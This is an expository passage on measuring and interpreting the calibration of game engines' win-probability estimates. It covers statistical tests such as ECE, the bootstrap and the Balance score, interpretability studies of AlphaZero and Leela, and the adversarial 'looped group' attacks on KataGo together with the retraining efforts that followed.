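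Suppose an engine resigns when its estimate falls to 2%, but would win 5% of the games it gives up. Of 100 positions it rates at 10%, it wins 10 and resigns the other 90. The diagram shows 10 wins in 100, which looks perfect. If the engine had played on, it would have won another 4.5 games on average, so the true figure is 14.5%.

When a network's own estimate is used to end a game early, the recorded result depends on the estimate being tested. Playing games to the end, or at least a random share of them, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, solves this problem. Using a different engine to adjudicate makes the labels less circular, but both engines may misjudge the same positions. Resignations by people don't raise this problem if the test is about how people actually play, because a player who resigns a drawn position has still lost the game.

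A limit on the number of moves leaves some games with no result at all. The project in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* looked for the best substitute by playing such games past the limit and comparing several estimates with what happened. Lower scores are better:

| Network | Estimate at the cutoff | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Fresh search | 0.444 | 0.756 |
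| Earlier | Material count | 0.491 | 0.851 |
| Later | Fresh search | 0.193 | 0.374 |
| Later | Material count | 0.388 | 0.707 |

These Brier scores probably add up the errors for win, draw and loss, so they aren't comparable with scores for a yes-or-no event. The search's score improved a lot between the two networks, but the material count's score also improved even though its method hadn't changed, so the later positions were probably easier to predict. The paper attributes the search's advantage to calibration, since the search already picked the right winner in more than 98% of the decisive games. But both measures also reward sharpness, so the scores alone don't show that calibration explains the advantage. The method of playing on to get a real result is the useful part for a calibration test.

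### 30,000 positions from 500 games

Suppose a tester collects 500 games with 60 positions from each, all with a favorite rated near 80%. If the 30,000 results were independent, the standard error of the observed win rate, meaning its typical chance error, would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30,000) = 0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points

But positions from one game share its result. If each game supplies m positions and the results of any two of them have a correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

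1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 60 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 30.5. This multiplies the standard error by √30.5, or about 5.5, bringing it to 1.3 percentage points. The 30,000 positions contain about as much information as 980 independent ones.

Suppose the favorites won 78% of the time, 2 points less than predicted. That gap is nearly nine times the smaller standard error, which would seem to prove overconfidence, but only 1.6 times the larger one, and a calibrated engine would miss by at least that much about one time in nine.

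The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. If the same side were the favorite in all 60 positions, their labels would be identical, the correlation would be 1 and the standard error 1.8 points. The correlation is lower when the lead changes hands, so that each player is the 80% favorite at some point. Either way, more positions from the same games soon stop helping:

| Positions from each of 500 games | Standard error if independent | Standard error with ρ = 0.5 |
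|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 points | 1.79 points |
| 10 | 0.57 points | 1.33 points |
| 60 | 0.23 points | 1.28 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.26 points |

The tester can reduce the standard error to half a percentage point by using more games, about 3,250 if ρ = 0.5 or 6,400 if ρ = 1.

In practice, nobody knows ρ, and it differs between bins. A bootstrap of whole games avoids having to estimate it. The tester draws 500 games with replacement from the original 500, keeping all the positions from each drawn game, and recalculates the win rate in every bin. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the win rates in a bin form its interval. This is easier than in the simplified football game, where Brill and colleagues had to refit the model to every new sample, because the network stays the same.

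Sometimes whole games are related too. If two engines play each opening twice with colors reversed, the bootstrap should draw the pair together.

Mishra resampled whole matches in the cricket study for this reason, estimating that resampling single balls would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about √120, or 11. The decision trees beat the exact model by 0.094 in log loss, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.174. The trees were better, but the size of their lead is very uncertain because the 18,010 balls came from only 164 matches.

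Dziwniel and Lu resampled whole games when they compared their network with Maia-3, but single positions when they measured the effect of the clock on predicted moves. Resampling single positions would be a much more serious problem for game results than for moves, because each position has its own move to predict but shares its result with every other position in the game.

### How much ECE is chance?

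Chance raises the ECE even of a perfectly calibrated engine, and a tester can work out by how much. In a bin with n independent results and a true winning chance p, the average gap between the win rate and the forecast is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, the resulting ECE is:

| Independent results | ECE of a perfectly calibrated engine |
|---|---|
| 500 | 4.5 points |
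| 5,000 | 1.4 points |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points |

Using 20 bins instead of 10 would raise each figure by about 40%. An ECE of 4 points could therefore indicate serious miscalibration in a large test but result from chance in a small one.

A simulation gives the right benchmark for any particular test. The tester picks one random position from each game and calculates the expected calibration error (ECE). A computer then replaces each real result with a weighted coin flip, using the engine's forecast as the probability of a win, and recalculates the ECE. Repeating the coin flips a thousand times shows the range of ECEs that a calibrated engine would produce on those positions.

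Choi and colleagues object to the expected calibration error (ECE) because the number of bins is arbitrary and can change which model looks better. They simulated two overconfident forecasters. One moved every true probability 10% of the way towards certainty, so that 60% became 64%, and the other moved each one 11% of the way. Their true calibration errors are 2.5 and 2.75 points. With 10,000 results, the more overconfident forecaster still got the lower ECE for some numbers of bins.

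They propose a measure without bins, the Balance score. If the favorite wins, the forecast gains 1 minus the favorite's probability. If the favorite loses, the forecast loses that probability. An 80% forecast thus gains 0.2 or loses 0.8, which averages zero if the favorite wins 80% of the time. Averaged over all positions, the rule simplifies to

Balance score = share of favorites that won − average probability given to favorites

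A negative score means the model is overconfident, and a positive score means it is underconfident. The League of Legends models scored +0.4 points after 5 minutes, −0.2 after 10 and −0.4 after 15.

The Balance score can miss miscalibration because opposite errors cancel. Suppose an engine overestimates Black's chance of winning by 10 percentage points in every position. It gives Black 70% in positions that Black wins 60% of the time, and 40% in an equal number that Black wins 30% of the time. Its forecast for the favorite is 10 points too high when Black is the favorite and 10 points too low when White is. The Balance score is therefore zero, while the ECE is 10 points. Choi and colleagues derive their score as an approximation of the true calibration error for models that are consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident, which does not describe this engine.

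They also report that the Balance score gets close to the true error with much less data than the ECE needs. The score avoids the ECE's upward bias but is still noisy. With 500 results and evenly spread probabilities, its standard error is about 1.8 points, which is large compared with the 2.5-point error in their example. The score is a useful check for overconfidence, but it can't replace the diagram.

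### Replaying one position

A diagram combines many positions. To test the number for a single one, the engine can play it out many times. In Spight's thread, Uberdude summarized two such tests from a discussion on GitHub. People there had taken positions from human opening sequences that ELF judged in an extreme way:

| Network | Estimate | Games | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
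| ELF | 4% | 50 | 22% | 13% to 35% |
| Leela Zero | 25% | 170 | 22% | 16% to 29% |

The intervals assume independent games. Leela Zero's estimate fits the results, but ELF's does not. If the true chance were 4%, a side would win 11 or more games out of 50 only about once in 270,000 tests. ELF had rated the other position at 1%, but the match from that position doesn't test ELF's forecast for its own games.

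The ELF result applies to the test's conditions, which differed slightly from ELF's own. The players had converted ELF's network to run in Leela Zero's program, with 1,600 simulations per move. Spight would have preferred at least 10,000, but doubted that this would close an 18-point gap. moha pointed out that random moves bring results closer to 50%. Another member, Tryss, replied to Spight that the estimates should be most accurate near the settings used in training, so a longer search wouldn't necessarily be a fairer test.

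Spight also mentioned regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for being extreme to turn out less extreme. That alone can't explain the gap between ELF's ratings and the results, because players win 4% of the positions that a calibrated engine rates at 4%, however unusual that rating is. It matters more that people picked these positions because ELF's rating of a human opening was striking. An engine is more likely to be wrong in such cases than in a random position with the same rating, so two hand-picked positions can't show how well calibrated either engine is overall. A tester could draw positions at random from each probability range and replay those, after checking that the engine doesn't play the same game every time.

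### Positions with a known answer

A tester can compare each value in a solved position with the result under perfect play, without any sampling error. Endgame tablebases give that result for every chess position with up to seven pieces. But a value head forecasts games between imperfect players, so its value may differ from the perfect result without being wrong.

Haque and colleagues tested a strong Leela network with 400 simulations per move on 54,031 three-piece positions, and it never spoiled a win or a draw. It also made no mistakes in 2.4 million positions with a king and rook on each side. When an engine plays this accurately, its games should end as the endgame tables predict, so a value far from the table result is also a poor forecast of those games. The exception is that an engine can keep a position won at every move without making progress, until the fifty-move rule makes the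 game a draw.

Haque and colleagues counted wrong moves and left the accuracy of the values for later work, but one of their examples shows how large an error can be. In a position with two winning king moves, the network preferred a third king move that only draws. It gave that move a value of 0.9144, equivalent to an expected score of 96%. The better-rated winning move got 0.8501, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. Haque and colleagues chose this example because the engine went wrong, so it isn't typical.

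Using 500 simulations per move, KataGo won 90.8% of its games against an exact solver on Husna's harder set of Go endgames. It kept every win on a second, easier set. Perfect play would win every game on the harder set, but a calibrated winrate for KataGo against this solver would average about 91% there. Husna suggests measuring winrate errors separately for winning and losing moves in future work.

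The Pokémon project *PokaiTrainer* shows why such a test should record both raw and search values. It reports 33 late-game positions where a search could guarantee a range containing the true value. For the worst-calibrated network, 79% of the raw values fell outside the guaranteed range. After a short search, the values fell inside it for every network tested. Search can reach actual results from positions this late, so it might correct much less in the middle of a game.

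### Can anyone predict the next change?

A tester can check the martingale condition in two ways, tracking the same player's chance of winning throughout. The average change from one forecast to the next should be close to zero at every forecast level, and one change should not help predict the next. Passing both checks doesn't prove calibration, but a clear failure shows a fault in the forecasts.

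The cricket model failed in the first way, because its forecasts drifted upwards. Mishra found almost no drift when the match was already decided, but up to 0.19 percentage points per ball when it was close.

Mishra looked for the scoring streaks in a similar way. After adjusting for the state of the match, the correlation between the runs scored on one ball and on the next was 0.044. Some of that could come from conditions that affect a whole innings, such as an easy pitch. To find out how much, Mishra shuffled the balls within each innings, which removes their order but keeps the shared conditions. The correlation fell to 0.008, so most of the original correlation came from the order of the balls. The same shuffle would work for changes in a Go engine's winrate.

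Search values can fail this test because they are averages over many simulations and so change slowly. In Spight's thread, moha described a search that rates a move at 70% and then finds a refutation that lowers its real value to 30%. After 3,000 simulations at 70% and 1,000 at 30%, the search still reports 60%, and anyone who knows about the refutation can predict that this number will keep falling.

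In a related but different test, Spight compared a shorter search with a longer one. His first count, in *Leela Elf applied to the Metta vs. Ben David game*, didn't yet adjust for the typical difference between the two. The difference changed sign 44 or 45 times in 135 comparisons, depending on how one counts a value of exactly zero. Random signs would have changed about 67 times, which is about four standard deviations more if each comparison is treated as a coin flip.

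Part of the shortfall arose because one search generally gave higher winrates than the other. Adjusting for this raised the count to 50, closer to the expected 68. Neither count shows that the shorter search's winrates were miscalibrated. Suppose the longer search can read a capturing race and the shorter one can't. The difference between their winrates will keep the same sign until the race is over, even if a 70% estimate from the shorter search is right on average for races of that type. Spight never compared either search's winrates with game results, and he cautioned that he had studied only one game, one engine and one setting.

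### Published results

The clearest published measurements come from video games. In Counter-Strike, two teams of five fight a series of short rounds. In *Valuing Player Actions in Counter-Strike*, Xenopoulos, Doraiswamy and Silva (2020) trained three models to predict which team would win the current round, using matches up to May 2019, and tested them on 18 million game states from the following months. The best model had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.249 for a forecast based only on the map. They judged all three models well calibrated on a reliability diagram with 100 bins, but didn't report an expected calibration error (ECE).

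The paper acknowledges that neighboring states in the training data are highly correlated, but notes that the test states come from separate matches. Using separate matches guards against memorization, but it doesn't make the 18 million test states independent of each other, so the diagram is less certain than the number of states suggests.

*ESTA* avoids most of this problem by drawing one state from each round. It reports ten-bin ECEs of 3.3% to 6.1% for five models on each of seven maps. The ECEs were highest on Ancient, the map with the fewest games, at 4.7% to 6.1%. Judging by the size of the data set, the test for that map had about 700 rounds, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 3.5% by chance. On Inferno, the map with the most games, the models had ECEs of 3.6% to 4.3%, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. Much of the measured error and of the difference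 between maps could therefore be noise.

The League of Legends models of Choi and colleagues had ECEs below 0.8%. A calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.5% by chance in tests of that size, so these models were very close to calibrated overall. Their lower ECE doesn't by itself show that they were better calibrated than the Counter-Strike models, because their tests were much larger, which reduces the ECE due to chance.

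Much less evidence is available for Go and chess. A limited search in December 2026 found no published reliability diagram or ECE for the value heads of KataGo, Leela Zero, Leela Chess Zero or the chess networks trained on human games. Dziwniel and Lu report accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues report a skill calibration error, but neither figure measures the calibration of win probabilities.

The 98,043 professional games in *PGD* are enough to test whether KataGo's winrates are calibrated for professionals. With one position from each game, a calibrated engine would have an ECE of about 0.3 points by chance, low enough for the test to detect an average error of 1 point. Testing KataGo's self-play forecasts would require new games from a fixed network.

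## What does the network base the number on, and where does that mislead it?

A reliability diagram can show that an engine's forecasts are too high or too low, but not what produced them. To find the cause, researchers compare the numbers inside the network with concepts that players already use, such as material and king safety, or change those numbers and see how the output changes. They have also found positions where very strong networks are confidently wrong. Some of these positions are so rare in ordinary games that they would hardly change the average calibration error.

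### Material first, king safety later

A network processes a position in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know whether AlphaZero's activations contain human chess concepts. Conventional engines have formulas for many of these concepts, from passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) to the safety of the king, so the researchers could automate the test:

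1. They ran a large set of positions through the network and recorded the activations in one layer.
2. They calculated a concept, such as the material balance, for each position with the conventional formula.
3. They fitted a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the concept. Such a fit is called a linear probe.
4. They repeated this for each concept, in every part of the network and at many stages of training.

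The probes predicted many concepts better from the activations than from the network's input, which suggests that the network computes related information rather than only copying its input. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's move choices were also changing quickly, and a second training run produced a very similar pattern. The predictions tended to be incomplete, so AlphaZero's knowledge isn't identical to the human concepts.

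For the value head, McGrath and colleagues worked in the other direction and predicted its output from a set of concepts. In simplified form, the fit is

V ≈ w₁ · material + w₂ · king safety + w₃ · mobility + …

where mobility measures how many squares a player's pieces attack. They fitted the weights at successive stages of training. Early on, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. One possible reason is that the first labels came from games between weak versions of AlphaZero, which could rarely punish an exposed king. If so, the weights reflect the players as well as the positions.

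A good fit shows that the value rises and falls with concepts that chess players consider important. It doesn't show that the value is a correct probability, because the fit compares the value with those concepts and not with the results of games. The fit also doesn't depend on how extreme the values are. If a network's log-odds doubled in every position, the same concepts would predict them just as well, with every weight doubled.

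The fitted weights don't show what causes the value either. McGrath and colleagues caution that their method measures only correlation. A player with more pieces usually has more mobility too, so the fit could give mobility a large weight even if the network uses only material. To find out whether the network uses mobility, a researcher has to intervene in the network.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then drops

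If material predicts the value well, we would expect the network to make mistakes in positions where the winning move gives up material. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports many such positions for Leela Chess Zero, although the study started with the policy head. The researchers read out a move from each of the network's 15 layers by switching off the later layers and passing the activations to the policy head. In many chess puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move above it.

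The dataset contains 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which the network failed to solve, and 23,601 that it solved, all from the Lichess puzzle database. Both sets include only puzzles that were hard for a weaker network. For the forgotten puzzles, the network also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead.

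The researchers suspected that the last layers favor safe play, so they tested this by shifting the activations in one late layer in a direction that makes the policy head give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved, while shifts in random directions helped much less. This is causal evidence, which probes can't provide, but it concerns the choice of move and not the value.

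The value head's average output differed sharply between the two sets:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the solution move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

When the policy head misses the winning move, the value head usually misses the win too. Some of the gap may arise because the player to move in a forgotten puzzle has a worse position apart from the winning move. But a win probability of 21.6% is very low for positions that contain a clear win, and it rises to 75.6% once the winning move is played. The second figure is probably raised by including only puzzles where the network could find the rest of the winning line.

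To compare the two heads, the researchers evaluated the position after every legal move and averaged the results, weighting each by the policy head's probability for that move. For the forgotten puzzles this average was 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the average came from the solution, which had a mean policy probability of 16.9%. The direct estimate is therefore roughly what one would expect for a player who picks moves at random using the policy head's probabilities.

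The match is closer on average than in some individual positions. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice leads to checkmate. The policy head gave the sacrifice a probability of 28.7%, and the value head put the chance of winning after it at 100.0%, so the average value over all moves, weighted by the policy, is about 29%. The value head's direct estimate for the original position was 12.3%. In two other published examples, the direct estimates were 8.3% and 4.5%, although the solution move alone contributes about 36 and 12 percentage points to the weighted average.

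Leela's training games are played using search, not by drawing moves directly from the policy head. When the researchers ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the solution. Multiplying this by the 75.6% chance of winning afterwards gives a rough estimate of 70%, which suggests that 21.6% is far too low for the games the value head is supposed to predict.

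Even so, these puzzles can't show that the value head is miscalibrated overall, because they all have a known win. Suppose an engine gives 20% to 1,000 positions in which a sacrifice looks possible, and the sacrifice works in 200 of them. The engine is calibrated on those 1,000 positions, but if someone makes puzzles out of the 200, it will have given 20% to positions that are all winning. Most sacrifices in ordinary games may well be bad, and a network that can't tell which ones are good has to give them all a low value.

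The policy and value heads share this error, so one is not an independent check on the other. Both are trained on the same games and use the output of the same last layer. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still had the right move before that layer's final step, and the value head also receives the result of that step. If the policy head gives a sacrifice a low probability and the value head rates the position as poor, their agreement adds little evidence that the position is poor.

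A search can still correct both heads, because the value head is much more accurate one move later. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the solution than after the move the policy head preferred. AlphaZero could play tic-tac-toe perfectly despite some false values for the same reason.

### Groups of stones that form a loop

Search doesn't help much if the value stays wrong for many moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such an error in KataGo by training an opponent to exploit it. They trained the opponent much as AlphaZero was trained, but it played against a fixed version of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. This took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

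The resulting program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. The program still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. But it was weak at ordinary Go and lost to one of the researchers, a novice.

KataGo's opponent won by getting it to build a large group of stones in a loop, then surrounding and capturing the group. A player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. Wu thinks the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along the group. In a loop, that information would come back to where it started, so the network would count the same liberties several times and the group would look very safe.

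Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, one with a closed loop and one without. The difference barely changed the real situation but dramatically changed the evaluations of many KataGo networks, which is strong evidence that the loop causes the error. In the 26th layer, the difference between the positions was concentrated in a few groups of activations, and later training against the attack changed the same groups. This helps locate the problem but doesn't confirm that the network counts liberties twice.

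In one game the researchers analyzed, KataGo played Black and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. This was reasonable, since White had opened badly and a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage. From move 74, White slowly surrounded a looped group of Black's stones. KataGo could have saved the group with a simple move at any time before move 189 and would then have won by a huge margin, but it never made that move and lost the game.

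In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before the capture. The attacking program's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

An earlier version of the attack shows that a network can forecast such games correctly. It exploited a different weakness, getting KataGo to end the game by passing while enemy stones still stood in territory that KataGo needed to count. In all 250 games against KataGo without search, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three (1.2%). The attacker's value head put the attacker's chance at 98.6% near the end of these games, and the attacker won 98.8%. A match between two averages is only weak evidence of calibration, but it suggests that KataGo's error came from its training games rather than from a limit on what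 neural networks can predict.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wang and colleagues stopped the passing attack with a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing was safe. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against the protected version, it learned to exploit looped groups, for which they had no similarly simple rule.

In December 2022, Wu began to start about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with looped groups. This defeated the original attacker but not new versions of it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two further rounds, with more such positions added to KataGo's training in between:

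| KataGo network | Attacker | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the extra training | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 1,600 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

The rates show that each repair worked mainly against the attacks used in training. They don't show whether KataGo improved from one year to the next, because both the attackers and the search lengths changed. Still, the attack on the May 2024 network succeeded less often than the original attack had on an unprotected network, which suggests that the extra training made KataGo harder to exploit. None of these tests covers networks released after May 2024.

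A longer search also helps, but not always. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. In five positions from games against a stronger attacker, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

### Why an average hides the error

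Looped groups are rare in normal play. Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 positions they lead KataGo to estimate a 99% chance of winning when it wins only 3% of the time, and that it is calibrated everywhere else. This 96-point gap would add at most 0.01 points to the ECE (96/10,000). A test with 50,000 independent results would contain about five of these positions, and their effect would be too small to distinguish from the 0.4 points of ECE that arise by chance.

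An opponent who looks for these positions changes their frequency without changing the network:

| Share of positions misjudged this way | Largest addition to the ECE |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points |
| 1 in 100 | 0.96 points |
| 1 in 2 | 48 points |

More test games of the usual kind would make the estimate in the first row more accurate, but they wouldn't reveal the risk in the last row. Measuring that risk requires an opponent that searches for weaknesses, or a separate set of positions chosen for their difficulty. Good average calibration is weak evidence of low error on those positions, and the reverse is also true.

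People can seek out these positions too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the program's games and used it without a computer to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server. The method worked even when the researcher gave that program nine free stones at the start. Others have since used it against several top programs. So how often looped groups occur depends on who is playing and what they know.

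### Was the number meant for such an opponent?

One could argue in the value head's defense that it is meant to forecast games between copies of KataGo, which don't normally set this trap.

This reply is convincing for the opening of the example game. The board at move 10 contained no sign that White was a program trained to exploit the network. An estimate of 90% may well have been correct for games between two copies of KataGo, and an ordinary strong player would have agreed that Black was ahead.

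That reply is still fair for the long stretch before move 189, but it is less reassuring. Black had a won position throughout, so the 99% estimate was close to the game-theoretic value. It was a bad forecast of this game because KataGo couldn't find a simple saving move. KataGo might still have won against a copy of itself, since the copy would probably not have surrounded the group.

The reply is weaker after move 189, when Black could no longer save the group. A player with a few months' experience might have seen the danger in time. A value near 99% at that stage is wrong against any opponent who would capture the stones. This stage can be short. In 25 games that the attacker won against KataGo at a low search setting, the capture could come about six moves after KataGo's last chance to win.

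Two copies of KataGo might both overlook the capture, in which case 99% could still be right for self-play. The extra training used to fix the weakness gives some evidence against this. It included games that started from positions with looped groups, and the value head was trained on their results. If the side with the looped group had won nearly all of these games, the results would have matched the old estimate. KataGo became much harder for the original attacker to beat, so the games probably ended differently from what the value head had predicted. But the policy head also learned from them, so the improvement may be partly due to better moves. Playing the 2022 network against itself from these positions and counting the wins would settle the question.

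Recalibration would not solve the problem either, because a recalibration curve applies the same correction to every position rated at 99%, whether or not it contains a looped group. Correcting these positions separately would require an extra input that identifies looped groups, and an analyst could add that only after someone had discovered the weakness.
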